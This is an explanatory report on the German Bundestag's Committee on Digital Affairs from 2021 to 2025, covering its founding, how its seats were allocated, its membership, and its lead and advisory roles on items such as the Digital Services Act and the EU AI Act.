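# The Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs, 2021–2025: founding, mandate and membership

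## How the committee was founded, from the parliamentary papers

The Committee on Digital Affairs (Ausschuss für Digitales) was a standing committee of the Bundestag, Germany's directly elected federal parliament. It worked from December 2021 until the Bundestag's 20th electoral term (Wahlperiode) ended in 2025, and Tabea Rößner of the Greens chaired it. It covered digital policy, including the digital work of the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV), which took that name in December 2021. Its predecessor, the Committee on the Digital Agenda (Ausschuss Digitale Agenda), dated from 2014.

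The motion that founded the committee covers it in one line, which gives its number, name and seat count. To understand the committee's purpose, a reader also needs the general rules for committees and the much more detailed papers of 2013 and 2014.

### What a standing committee does

The Bundestag takes its final decisions in plenary session, where all members may vote. A standing committee prepares those decisions in one policy field for a whole electoral term. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2024), described committees as greatly relieving the plenary, since much of the expert discussion and of parliament's scrutiny of the government takes place in them. Committee seats are allocated in proportion to the size of the parliamentary groups (Fraktionen). A group consists of members of one party, or of the allied CDU and CSU, organised as a unit.

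Four sections of the Bundestag's rules of procedure (Geschäftsordnung) are most relevant here: § 54 on standing committees, § 57 on their size, § 62 on their tasks and § 63 on the lead committee. § 62 describes committees as "preparatory decision-making bodies", which Wimmel (2015), in *Die Ausschüsse des Bundestages in der Euro-Krise*, explained as a duty to recommend decisions to the plenary on whatever the plenary has referred to them (Überweisung). Every bill goes to committee at its first reading, so the Bundestag cannot pass a law that no committee has discussed. The plenary also refers motions. The President usually refers government reports and ordinances without a debate, according to the Bundestag administration's guide to committee work.

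Many items concern several fields. For these, one committee becomes the lead committee (federführend), and the others become advisory committees (mitberatend) and send it their opinions. Only the lead committee makes a recommendation to the plenary, which can be to adopt, amend or reject the item, or to declare it settled. If it has made no recommendation after ten sitting weeks, a parliamentary group or five per cent of the Bundestag's members can demand a report on the reasons for the delay.

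The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 3. Sitzung* (2014), an early agenda of the Committee on the Digital Agenda, includes a motion on strengthening Germany as a place for technology firms and start-ups, largely through the digital economy. The Committee on Economic Affairs and Energy had the lead on the motion. The Committee on the Digital Agenda was one of four advisory committees, alongside those for transport, education and culture, and all four had to submit their votes by 19 March 2014.

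A committee can also take up a matter in its own field without a referral, chiefly to question the government. This right, called self-referral (Selbstbefassung), lets members get information and challenge ministers, but it does not put a decision before the plenary, because committees make recommendations only on referred items.

According to the administration's figures, committees received more than 5,000 referred items between 2017 and 2021. Many items went to several committees at once, which led to over 18,500 separate deliberations. An average item therefore passed through three or four committees, only one of which had the lead, so most committee work on referred items is advisory. Committees also took up more than 4,500 further topics by self-referral. In 2021, referral already worked the way the guide describes. The guide postdates a reform of the rules in January 2023, but that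 reform concerned the openness of meetings, the rights of third parties and the publication of minutes.

According to the Bundestag's official directory of committees, the *Verzeichnis der Ausschüsse* (2025), the constitution requires only four committees (foreign affairs, defence, petitions and European Union affairs), and ordinary statutes require two more. The Bundestag decides on the rest after each election, so it was not obliged to have a digital committee in 2014 or to keep one in 2021. The parliamentary groups first agree on the committees' names and sizes, then as a rule submit a joint motion. After the plenary adopts it, each committee is formally constituted at its first meeting, which the President or a vice-president opens before handing over to the chair.

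### The predecessor and its written mandate

Before 2014 the Bundestag had no standing committee for digital policy. In the late 1990s and 2000s the culture committee had a subcommittee on "new media". On 4 March 2010 the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission (Enquete-Kommission) on the internet and digital society. An inquiry commission is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a subject together, and this one had 17 of each. Its members split into twelve project groups, on subjects from copyright to net neutrality. The commission broadcast all 20 of its meetings online, although sessions were usually closed.

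The commission's final report, the Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“*, appeared on 5 April 2013. In the foreword, the commission's chair, Axel E. Fischer, counted the call for a permanent committee among the most important results of three years' work. He argued that home affairs, law and economic policy would remain separate fields, but that parliament now had to consider each of them in light of an increasingly digital world. This argument supports a committee that works across the others' fields, but it leaves open what such a committee would decide, since the others would keep those fields.

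After the election of September 2013, most standing committees began work on 15 January 2014. The digital committee was set up a month later by a separate motion, paper 18/482, signed by all four groups then in the Bundestag: CDU/CSU, the Social Democrats (SPD), Die Linke and the Greens. The plenary adopted the motion on 13 February, and Vice-President Petra Pau opened the committee's first meeting six days later, with 16 full members. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Neuer Ausschuss wird Digitale Agenda vorantreiben* (2014), Lars Klingbeil, the group's spokesman on digital affairs, called the committee a milestone and expected it to help draw the political lessons of the NSA affair, the disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

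Unlike its successor, this committee had a written mandate. The secretariat summarised it in the Bundestag's *Der Ausschuss Digitale Agenda* (2017), the closing record of the committee's first term. According to this summary, the committee was to do justice to the growing importance of internet policy, anchor parliament's work on the effects of digitalisation permanently, and press for the inquiry commission's remaining recommendations. The summary lists these purposes but includes no ministry for the committee to oversee and no body of law on which it would lead.

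In October 2014 von Notz, Rößner and colleagues (2014) complained in an opposition motion, *Den digitalen Wandel politisch gestalten*, that the committee had gone for months without being the lead committee on anything. They blamed the government for not bringing digital policy together as the inquiry commission had wanted. Worse, in their view, ministers had written a programme called the "Digital Agenda 2014–2017" without involving the parliamentary committee of the same name, despite repeated requests. Rößner would chair the successor committee seven years later. Although the motion came from the opposition, the secretariat's record supports its central point. Because the committee's subjects cut across other fields, it normally had an advisory role and otherwise took up subjects on its own initiative, through self-referral. It still held 70 closed meetings and 22 public hearings by 2017.

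*Wie verankert man Digitalpolitik in der Bundesregierung?* (Rieger 2014), written outside parliament, also describes responsibility for digital policy as scattered across the government. The economics ministry kept most of telecommunications policy, while the interior ministry had data protection, cybersecurity and the government's own IT. Broadband expansion had moved in December 2013 to the transport ministry, which became the Ministry for Transport and Digital Infrastructure. The transport committee used the same words in its title from then on. The only ministry with "digital" in its name therefore already had the transport committee as its counterpart, rather than the Committee on the Digital Agenda.

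The Bundestag renewed the committee after the next election. The committee held its constituent meeting on 31 January 2018 with 21 members, and over the term it was the lead committee for four items, all strategy papers. Much of its other work came through self-referral, which members used in nearly every meeting, according to the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda 19. Wahlperiode (2017–2021)* (2021).

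### November and December 2021

After the election of September 2021, as after the previous two, the parliamentary groups put off forming committees. The parties were still negotiating a coalition and did not yet know which ministries there would be. On 11 November 2021 the Bundestag therefore set up an interim main committee (Hauptausschuss), on a motion by the three groups about to form the government: the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP. It had 31 members under the Bundestag's President, Bärbel Bas, and could deal only with what the plenary referred to it. It was to dissolve once the standing committees had constituted themselves.

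On 8 December, the day Olaf Scholz's government took office, the leaders of all six parliamentary groups signed the founding motion. These were the three governing groups, CDU/CSU, Die Linke and the right-wing AfD. The motion was published the next day as paper 20/228, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2021). It cites § 54 and § 57(1) of the rules and lists 25 standing committees with the number of members for each, ending with the Committee on Digital Affairs, which has 34. A further paragraph restricts who may attend the committees for foreign affairs and defence, and the interior committee when it deals with internal security, but does not restrict attendance at the digital committee.

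The plenary vote must have taken place between 8 and 15 December 2021, but neither the motion nor the official directory records the exact day. The directory lists the standing committees as in place from 15 December, and a committee cannot constitute itself before the plenary has established it.

The Committee on Digital Affairs probably held its first meeting on 15 December 2021, though the evidence is indirect and not confirmed by the committee's own minutes. The directory's notes record that six other committees, including those for home affairs and health, held their constituting meetings that day, a Wednesday, which is the usual day for committee meetings. Schmidt (2021), a deputy leader of the SPD group, wrote to her constituents on 17 December that the committees had constituted themselves that week. The directory lists no separate date for the Committee on Digital Affairs, but it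 gives such dates only for committees that started late or did not last the term.

### A name, a size and no tasks

Paper 20/228 does not describe the tasks of any of its 25 committees, and the groups attached no reasons. CDU/CSU and the SPD used the same formula of names and numbers when they founded the next term's committees in the Bundestag's *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2025), so the omission is not evidence of indifference to digital policy. The exception was 2014, when the groups were adding a new kind of committee and felt they had to explain it.

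Because no reasons were given for the new name or the larger size, we can only compare the list of committees with the previous one. The committees below changed noticeably, while some others hardly changed.

| Committee, 2017–2021 | Members | Committee in paper 20/228 | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and Digital Infrastructure | 43 | Transport | 34 |
| Digital Agenda | 21 | Digital Affairs | 34 |
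| Economic Affairs and Energy | 49 | Economic Affairs | 34 |
| (none) | – | Climate Action and Energy | 34 |
| Construction, Housing, Urban Development and Municipalities | 24 | Housing, Urban Development, Construction and Municipalities | 34 |

"Energy" moved from the title of the economic affairs committee to that of the new climate committee, and "consumer protection" moved from the legal committee's title to the environment committee's. "Digital infrastructure" was dropped from the transport committee's title and appears in no other, but "Digital Affairs" is broad enough to include it. The administration's guide supports this reading. The Bundestag usually sets up one committee for each ministry, but the guide singles out Transport and Digital Affairs as each covering part of the same ministry, the BMDV. The link to a ministry is the largest change from the predecessor committee, which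 had no ministry of its own. It may also explain the new name, since "Digital Agenda" had been the title of a government programme that ended in 2017, while "Digital Affairs" describes a field, though nothing in the groups' motion confirms this.

The rise from 21 members to 34 looks more like a move to a standard size for a mid-ranking committee than an estimate made for digital policy in particular. According to the guide, the Bundestag sets the size of a committee partly by the work it expects, but all five committees in the right-hand column received exactly 34 members, whether they had been larger before, like transport, or smaller, like housing. The increase still shows a gain in standing. In the previous term, only five of the other 23 committees were smaller than the Committee on the Digital Agenda; in the new list, seven were smaller than Digital Affairs and thirteen were larger.

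The directory lists the committee with 33 members, whereas the motion gave it 34. Every committee that the motion gave 34 members has 33 in the directory, and several larger ones have gained a member, which suggests that committee sizes were generally adjusted after the founding. The directory gives the committee the number 23, which the Committee on the Digital Agenda had previously held.

Paper 20/228 establishes that the committee existed, how large it was to be and which other committees stood beside it. It does not establish the limits of the committee's field. Those limits mattered because § 62 lets a committee refer matters to itself only within its field, and whoever refers a bill has to choose a lead committee. A fuller text would probably have settled less than expected, since the predecessor had a mandate backed by every group in 2014 and still was not lead committee on anything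 in its first months. Data protection and the government's own IT, which Rieger had found in the interior ministry, are digital affairs in the ordinary sense. A bill on either could go to the interior committee or the digital one, and the motion of December 2021 contains no rule for choosing between them.

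## Who sat on it, from the membership lists

The founding motion gave the committee 34 seats but did not name its members. The committee's minutes open with a list of full members and their substitutes. A substitute may attend any meeting but votes only in place of an absent full member from the same group. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2022), an extract from the minutes of 6 July 2022, lists ten full members from the SPD, nine from CDU/CSU, five from the Greens, four each from the FDP and the AfD, and two from Die Linke. The governing groups (SPD, Greens and FDP) therefore held 19 of the 34 seats, one more than they needed for a majority.

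### How the groups divided 34 seats

The Bundestag uses the Sainte-Laguë method to work out the proportional shares required by § 12 of its rules of procedure. The method divides the size of each group by the same number and rounds the result to the nearest whole seat. The divisor has to rise if this gives too many seats in total and fall if it gives too few. A sensible first guess is the average number of members per seat. In December 2021 the six groups had 734 members, including 82 for the AfD (Brady, 2021, *Far-right AfD left out in the cold*), which works out at just under 21.6 members for each of the 34 seats. A divisor of 21.5 gives exactly the seats in the minutes.

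| Group | Members, December 2021 | Divided by 21.5 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 206 | 9.58 | 10 |
| CDU/CSU | 197 | 9.16 | 9 |
| Greens | 118 | 5.49 | 5 |
| FDP | 92 | 4.28 | 4 |
| AfD | 82 | 3.81 | 4 |
| Die Linke | 39 | 1.81 | 2 |
| Total | 734 | – | 34 |

Any divisor between about 21.46 and 21.68 gives the same result. The SPD's tenth seat was the last of the 34, and a 35th would have gone to the Greens, whose quotient fell just short of rounding up to six. The governing groups held 55.9 per cent of the committee's seats, close to their 56.7 per cent share of the plenary members in the table.

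The choice of method mattered most to Die Linke, the smallest group. According to the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2022), the Bundestag kept the older d'Hondt method in reserve in case Sainte-Laguë failed to reproduce the majority. D'Hondt rounds every result down, which favours large groups. On the same figures, it would have given CDU/CSU ten seats and Die Linke only one. The governing groups would still have had 19.

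### The chair and her deputy

Committee chairs also go to the groups by strength. The Bundestag's *Besetzung des Ausschussvorsitzes nach Fraktionsstärke* (2022), a chapter of the parliament's data handbook, sets out the procedure. The Sainte-Laguë method determines how many chairs each group receives. The groups then try to agree in the Council of Elders (Ältestenrat), the Bundestag's steering body, on which group chairs which committee. If they cannot agree, they take turns picking committees in an order set by the same calculation.

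The chapter lists four of the 25 chairs for the Greens, as the method predicts. Their 118 members divided by 29.4, a divisor that yields 25 chairs in all, is 4.01. The chairs named in the Bundestag's directory of committees also include four Greens, but one fewer from the SPD and one more from CDU/CSU than the chapter lists. Besides digital affairs, the Greens chaired the committees for the environment, for education and research, and for European Union affairs.

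It is less clear why the Greens took the digital affairs chair. According to the chapter, the groups have settled chairs by agreement in the Council of Elders since 2014, but it does not describe the bargaining of December 2021. The Greens had cared about the subject for some time, and Rößner had signed the 2014 complaint about the old committee's weak position. A deliberate choice is therefore plausible, but the Greens may instead have accepted this committee in exchange for another.

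When a parliamentary group is allocated a committee chair, it chooses who will fill the post, and its lead member on the committee proposes that person at the first meeting. By custom, the committee confirms the proposal by acclamation. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the 20th term was the first in which every committee held a vote instead. The committees for home affairs, health and development voted down the AfD's candidates, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht dismissed the AfD's complaints in September 2024. The dispute did not involve the digital committee because its chair belonged to the Greens.

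Tabea Rößner, a former journalist, sat in the Bundestag from 2009 to 2025. The Bundestag's *Stellvertretende Mitglieder*, dated 12 March 2014, lists her as one of two Green substitutes on the predecessor committee, and she was a substitute again in June 2021. Jens Koeppen (CDU/CSU) was the predecessor's first chair, followed by Jimmy Schulz (FDP), who died in office in November 2019, and Manuel Höferlin (FDP). Schulz and Höferlin were opposition members, while Rößner belonged to a governing group, though Volker Wissing, the minister whose digital work her committee oversaw, came from a different governing party, the FDP.

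Her deputy was Anna Kassautzki of the SPD, who entered the Bundestag in 2021 by winning Angela Merkel's former constituency. Governing parties therefore held both of the committee's top posts. In the previous term, the FDP had held the chair while in opposition, and Hansjörg Durz of the governing CDU/CSU had been deputy.

The chair's formal powers, in §§ 59 to 61 of the rules, are mostly procedural. She prepares, convenes and runs the meetings and carries out the committee's decisions. She can call a meeting on her own authority within the timetable of the Council of Elders, and must call one if a group or a third of the members demands it. She sets the agenda unless the committee has already decided on one. She has one vote, like every other member, and cannot break a tie, which defeats the motion.

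Rößner also could not compel outsiders to attend. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) records that she invited X, TikTok and Meta to a debate on 29 January 2025. All three declined. After a second request by email, only X replied, and it declined again. Rößner called this unacceptable and held the debate without them. During it she introduced herself as the Greens' rapporteur and asked her group's questions while chairing, which shows that she did not have to be neutral on the subject as chair.

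### Veterans, newcomers and lead members

Most of the committee was new to the job. Comparing the July 2022 list with the one for June 2021 in the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), only seven of the 34 full members had been full members of the predecessor:

- Hansjörg Durz and Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU)
- Falko Mohrs and Jens Zimmermann (SPD)
- Anke Domscheit-Berg and Petra Sitte (Die Linke)
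- Joana Cotar (AfD)

Rößner and Marc Biadacz of CDU/CSU went from substitute to full member. Die Linke kept both of its members, but none of the FDP's four appears on the earlier list. Höferlin, who had chaired the predecessor committee until the election, became a substitute. The comparison leaves out anyone who had left the old committee before June 2021, so it somewhat understates the new committee's experience.

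Each group also has a lead member (Obmann or Obfrau), who settles the order of business and speaking times with the chair and the other lead members. The 2021 record lists all six for the predecessor committee, and three of them, Zimmermann, Cotar and Domscheit-Berg, later sat on the new committee. The later membership lists do not mark lead members. The best evidence is a procedural argument on 13 December 2023, recorded in the Bundestag's verbatim minutes, *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). Zimmermann reported what the lead members had discussed that morning and spoke for Kemmer as well, and Tobias Bacherle of the Greens defended their agreement. Zimmermann, Kemmer and Bacherle were therefore probably the lead members for the SPD, CDU/CSU and the Greens at that point. The exchange does not indicate who the lead members for the FDP and the AfD were.

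A list that doesn't mark lead members is a poor guide to influence, and sometimes a misleading one. When the committee questioned a government-appointed panel of research experts on 6 July 2022, Sabine Grützmacher opened for the Greens, although that day's list has her only as a substitute. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists Anna Christmann, another Green, as a substitute, but she attended that meeting, on 15 November 2023, for the economics ministry as its commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups. A list for one committee also leaves out the influence members gain through other committees. Zimmermann, for example, knew the background to a late change in the budget because he had discussed it in the finance committee.

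Seat numbers are also a misleading guide to debate, because the committee allotted speaking time by group, for example three minutes per group in each round in November 2023. Die Linke's two members could together speak for as long as the SPD's ten, although they had only a fifth as many votes.

### How the majority disappeared

Of the 34 full members in July 2022, 29 were still voting members under the same name in January 2025. CDU/CSU and the FDP had not replaced anyone. Tim Klüssendorf took over Mohrs's seat for the SPD, and Grützmacher became a full member for the Greens. The later lists replace the AfD's Barbara Lenk with Barbara Benkstein, most likely the same member under a new surname.

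Cotar left the AfD in November 2022 but stayed on the committee. Members without a group have an advisory role on committees, so they can speak and propose motions but not vote. The AfD gave her old seat to Edgar Naujok, so the committee still had 34 votes.

Die Linke's split had a larger effect. Its group dissolved on 6 December 2023, after Sahra Wagenknecht and nine others broke away. A group needs at least five per cent of the Bundestag's members, and the 28 who remained were too few. A week later the committee's list had no seats for Die Linke. Sitte was no longer on it, and Domscheit-Berg was an advisory member alongside Cotar. The committee then had 32 voting members, 19 of them from the governing groups.

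At that meeting the committee wrote down the rule it had been using for Cotar. An advisory member could ask questions for half the time given to a group, up to two minutes, and only once per agenda item. Domscheit-Berg objected that the others could hold a short first round, in which she would get one minute, and then a long second round without her. She called the rule "highly undemocratic". Bacherle replied that the first round had never been the shorter one. Zimmermann pointed out that three members without a group could together get six minutes in a round where a group with nine or ten members got four. The text did allow what Domscheit-Berg feared, but it could also be generous to individual members. The committee adopted the rule against the votes of the AfD.

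This arrangement was temporary. At the start of February, the Bundestag (2024) published a recommendation from the Council of Elders on two applications for recognition as a *Gruppe*, a status with fewer rights than a parliamentary group. One came from the 28 remaining members of Die Linke and the other from Wagenknecht's ten, now called BSW. The Bundestag's plenary record lists both applications with a motion to change the size of the committees, *Mitgliederzahl in den Ausschüssen* (Bundestag, 2024). That motion amends the plenary's decision "of 9 December 2021", the date of the founding vote, which the founding motion doesn't give.

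The change in size explains why the directory lists 33 committee members instead of 34. With the same divisor of 21.5, Die Linke's 28 members come to 1.30, or one seat, and BSW's ten come to 0.47, or none. Assuming the other groups kept their December 2021 sizes, a 34th seat would have gone to the Greens. Reducing the total to 33 left every other group with the same number of seats as before.

| Date of list | SPD | CDU/CSU | Greens | FDP | AfD | Die Linke | Votes | Advisory members |
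|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| 15 November 2023 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| 13 December 2023 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| 29 January 2025 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 33 | 1 |

The last row counts Domscheit-Berg as a voting member again because the list now places her under Die Linke instead of among the members without a group. Members of a *Gruppe* evidently took part in committee votes, since a March 2024 report records Die Linke as abstaining in the legal affairs committee (Bundestag, 2024).

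None of this endangered the coalition, which had 19 of the 33 votes until it lost its majority in November 2024, when the FDP left the government. Seats depend on a group's size, not on whether it governs, so the FDP kept its four, and Rößner and Kassautzki kept their posts. The SPD and the Greens now had only 15 votes, two short of a majority. They could reach 19 with the FDP or 24 with CDU/CSU, but only 16 with Die Linke. Because abstentions do not count, they could also win by 15 to 14 against CDU/CSU, the FDP and Die Linke if everyone attended and all four AfD members abstained.

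## Where it led and where it advised, from the agendas

The agendas of the Committee on Digital Affairs list the lead and advisory committees for every referred item, and are the best evidence of how far the committee outgrew its predecessor's advisory role. It led on platform regulation, digital identity and the EU's AI Act, but other committees still led on most of the items it considered.

### The predecessor's four papers and the new leads

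Between 2014 and 2017 the Committee on the Digital Agenda usually advised rather than led. Between 2017 and 2021 it led on only four items, according to the Bundestag's closing record. These were the German government's digitalisation strategy, the outline of its data strategy, the data strategy itself and the European Commission's own data strategy. In February 2021 the committee held a hearing on the two German data papers, where experts praised the analysis but wanted more concrete measures and faster action. On 19 May 2021 it took note of all four papers, which closed the items without approving, rejecting or changing them. The plenary had referred the digitalisation strategy to it in February 2019.

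After 2021 the committee led on more substantial items. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 25. Sitzung* (2022) lists it as lead committee for the EU's proposed Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for online platforms and other intermediaries. It also led on the proposal for a European digital identity (Bundestag, *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung*, 2022) and the network regulator's report on telecommunications (Bundestag, *Tagesordnung 78. Sitzung*, 2024). Rieger had found in 2014 that telecommunications was mostly the economics ministry's responsibility.

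Leading on an EU proposal differs from leading on a German bill because the EU institutions decide on the proposal, and the Bundestag can at most adopt a position towards the German government under Article 23(3) of the constitution. The committee took up the DSA proposal on 14 December 2022, four weeks after the DSA had entered into force, with the law professor Jürgen Kühling as its guest. Any influence on the negotiations had to come earlier, for example when the government reported on them in February 2022.

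The committee was quicker with digital identity. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 13. Sitzung* (2022) announces a 4 July 2022 public hearing on the proposal. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 52. Sitzung* (2023) records that the committee heard a public report in November 2023 on the negotiations, which were still going on.

### A count of eight agendas

Some committees publish totals at the end of a term. The Bundestag's *Chronik* (2025), the environment committee's closing report, counts 605 referred items for 2021–2025. These include 133 EU papers and 123 bills, ordinances, motions and reports on which that committee led. The wording does not make clear whether it also led on all the EU papers, so it led on between 20 and 42 per cent of the items.

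No such total is readily available for the Committee on Digital Affairs, so the table counts the referred items on eight agendas from its first 80 meetings. These agendas are not a random sample. The table counts each paper separately and leaves out self-referrals and the committee's opinion on the budget.

| Meeting | Items as lead committee | Items as advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2022 | 1 | 8 |
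| 6 July 2022 | 2 | 5 |
| 14 December 2022 | 1 | 21 |
| 8 February 2023 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 September 2024 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 December 2024 | 9 | 24 |
| 29 January 2025 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | 15 | 110 |

The committee led on 12 per cent of these items, and the share is the same if the five items that appear on two agendas are counted only once. Without the meeting of 4 December 2024, the share falls to 6 of 92 items. The coalition had collapsed a month before that meeting, so the committee was probably clearing a backlog before the election; the regulator's report on the agenda covered 2020 and 2021. The gap between the digital committee's share and the environment committee's is wide enough to suggest that the digital committee led less often, although the environment committee's figure is a share of referrals rather than agenda items.

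Ten of the 15 lead items were EU documents, four were AfD motions and one was the regulator's report. None was a German bill. The committee led on an important one in 2024, but it does not appear in this small sample. The 110 advisory items came from 16 other committees, most often those for economic affairs (19), legal affairs (16), health (15) and home affairs (13).

Even a complete count would be a poor measure of influence, because it gives every paper the same weight. The advisory items of 14 December 2022 included the EU's assessments of the Polish and Dutch recovery plans, on which a digital committee had little to add. Referrals also do not show how members spent their time. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2023), two government reports that nobody had referred to the committee take up nearly all of the 28 pages, and the four referred items share the last page.

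### The German law on digital services

The DSA applies directly in every member state, but each state has to choose its own supervisors and set penalties. The BMDV (2024) listed the German bill for this among its own digital bills. The new supervisor was to sit inside the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which belonged to the economics ministry. According to the bill, printed as a Bundestag paper, the Chancellor's decree of 8 December 2021 nevertheless made the BMDV responsible for this law. That probably helped the digital committee become the lead committee instead of the economic affairs committee.

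According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024), the plenary debated the bill on 18 January 2024 and referred it to the digital committee as lead and to 14 advisory committees. The digital committee spent its whole 57th meeting on a public hearing on the bill, according to the Bundestag transcript. On 23 February the participating committees received the comments of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, with the federal government's reply. Germany was late by then, because the DSA had applied in full since 17 February.

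The committees for home affairs, legal affairs, finance, the budget, economic affairs, agriculture, labour, family and health all voted on 20 March, the same day as the lead committee. All nine recommended adopting the bill, with the coalition in favour and CDU/CSU and the AfD against. Six of them also voted on the coalition's amendments, which had the digital committee's paper number, 20(23)211. The plenary vote was a day away, so the committees had little chance to change a text prepared elsewhere, though the budget committee added a resolution of its own.

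The amendments made real changes, many of them to protect the new supervisor's independence:

- The head of the supervisory office had to have relevant expertise, and the post had to be publicly advertised.
- The head could not own or run a digital company, sit on its board, or belong to a government or legislature.
- The office had to set up an accessible system for complaints.
- The government had to report to the Bundestag every year on the suspected crimes notified to the federal police under the law.

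The committee also drafted a resolution asking the government to look for another way, within EU law, of making website operators reachable. German law required them to publish a contact address, which for some journalists and people facing online abuse meant their home address. The resolution also called for a planned law against digital violence to carry over the rule that non-European platforms must name a recipient in Germany for legal documents.

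The committee approved the amended bill with the votes of the SPD, Greens and FDP. CDU/CSU and the AfD voted against it, and Die Linke abstained but voted for the resolution. The plenary passed the law on 21 March, nine weeks after the referral, and also adopted the resolution, according to the Bundestag's notice to the Bundesrat (Bundestag, 2024).

The committee later led on a more technical measure in the same field, an ordinance on services that manage users' consent, for example to cookies. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024) on the ordinance is dated 16 October.

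### What stayed with other committees

The founding motion had left open whether the government's own IT and data protection would go to the digital committee or the interior committee. On these agendas, both went to the interior committee.

The Online Access Act (Onlinezugangsgesetz) obliges public authorities to offer their services online. When the AfD proposed requirements for its revision, the interior committee led and the digital committee was the only adviser, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 29. Sitzung* (2023). The interior committee also led on a government bill on the IT state treaty, under which the federal government and the states coordinate public IT. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 70. Sitzung* (2024) lists the digital and budget committees as advisers on the bill, with votes due on 25 September 2024. Here the digital committee submitted an opinion and the interior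 committee made the recommendation to the plenary, whereas on the digital services law other committees had voted on the digital committee's amendments.

The interior committee also led on the Commission's reports on EU data protection law and on the proposed regulation against child sexual abuse online. Die Linke's motion for the Bundestag to adopt a formal position on that regulation went to the interior committee too, although the first signatory, Domscheit-Berg, was a member of the digital committee. EU product safety rules went to the economic affairs committee, as the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 5. Sitzung* (2022) shows.

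The agendas also name the ministry that reported to parliament on each EU document, which suggests how the Bundestag chose the lead committee. The digital committee led on every EU document on these eight agendas that the BMDV had reported on. Its link to a ministry, which its predecessor had lacked, therefore seems to have brought it work of its own. But that link cannot fully explain which documents the committee led on, because it also led on the AI Act, which the economics ministry reported on.

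### Artificial intelligence

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was the most prominent AI item to reach the committee, but several related items went elsewhere. The table draws on the agenda of 4 December 2024 and the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 80. Sitzung* (2025).

| EU document | Lead committee | Reporting ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for the AI Act | Digital Affairs | Economic Affairs |
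| Decision to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention | Digital Affairs | Justice |
| Proposal for a directive on liability for AI | Legal Affairs | Justice |
| Proposal to open European supercomputers to AI start-ups | Education and Research | Research |
| Communication on AI start-ups and innovation | Education and Research | Research |

The digital committee led on the general rules for AI, while liability and research went to the committees that already covered those fields. Seven committees advised on the AI Act, including those for home affairs, legal affairs and economic affairs.

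The economics ministry reported on the AI Act in June 2021, under the previous government, and again in July 2024, so it was the ministry that answered to parliament for the proposal. The agendas do not show how much other ministries took part in the negotiations. This was awkward for the committee, because the BMDV, the ministry it was there to oversee, was not mainly responsible for the largest digital law on which the committee led.

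The committee's predecessor had already held hearings on the effects of robotics on the economy, work and society in June 2016 and on AI and robotics in March 2017, according to the Bundestag's record of that term. The new committee followed the AI Act partly through government reports, some of which it heard in private. On 1 March 2023 Domscheit-Berg asked the committee to hear in public the next meeting's report on generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The report was to explain how the negotiators on the AI Act planned to regulate such systems. The majority refused, and the minutes do not record why.

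The committee discussed AI in public on 15 November 2023. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists a government report on the AI Safety Summit, held near London two weeks earlier. The next item was a CDU/CSU motion for Germany to take a committed and "innovation-friendly" part in shaping the AI Act. The digital committee led on this motion, which let the Bundestag express a view about three weeks before the EU's negotiators reached their deal. But the motion came from the opposition, and the coalition had the votes to reject it.

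The proposal was still on the committee's agenda on 4 December 2024, four months after the AI Act had entered into force. None of these agendas lists a position adopted by the Bundestag. The plenary may have adopted one on another occasion, but by December 2024 a position could no longer affect the text.

### Questioning Twitter

Self-referral allowed the committee to act even when it had no lead items. On 8 February 2023, for example, its agenda had 14 advisory items and no lead items, but the first three subjects after the announcements were self-referrals. The first was a public session with Ronan Costello, listed on the agenda as Twitter's head of government affairs for Europe.

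The committee wanted to know how Twitter was applying the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), Germany's existing law on illegal content on social networks, and how it was preparing for the DSA. Parliament's television channel streamed the session live. The next item, a government report on a legal dispute with Twitter, was not marked as public.

The committee's predecessor had worked in a similar way. It held talks with Google, Facebook and Twitter, and questioned a Facebook representative about the misuse of user data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But self-referral depended on guests being willing to attend, and in January 2025 X, formerly Twitter, declined the committee's invitation. The committee could not recommend a decision on German platform law until the plenary referred the digital services bill to it, about a year after Costello's session.

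### One lead committee or a task for all

Rößner and her Green colleagues had argued for a stronger committee in 2014, when they blamed the government for not bringing digital policy together. The AfD made a similar criticism in its motion for a separate digital ministry, the digital committee's only lead item on 16 February 2022. The digital services law supports the Greens' argument, because the digital committee, as lead committee, held the hearing, prepared the amendments and drafted the resolution, while advisory committees had little influence at the end.

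The government argued the opposite in an answer to parliament (Bundestag, 2022). Like the predecessor's secretariat, it described digitalisation as a cross-cutting subject that affects every area of life and therefore every ministry. The BMDV would lead on a new digital strategy, but all the other ministries would take part.

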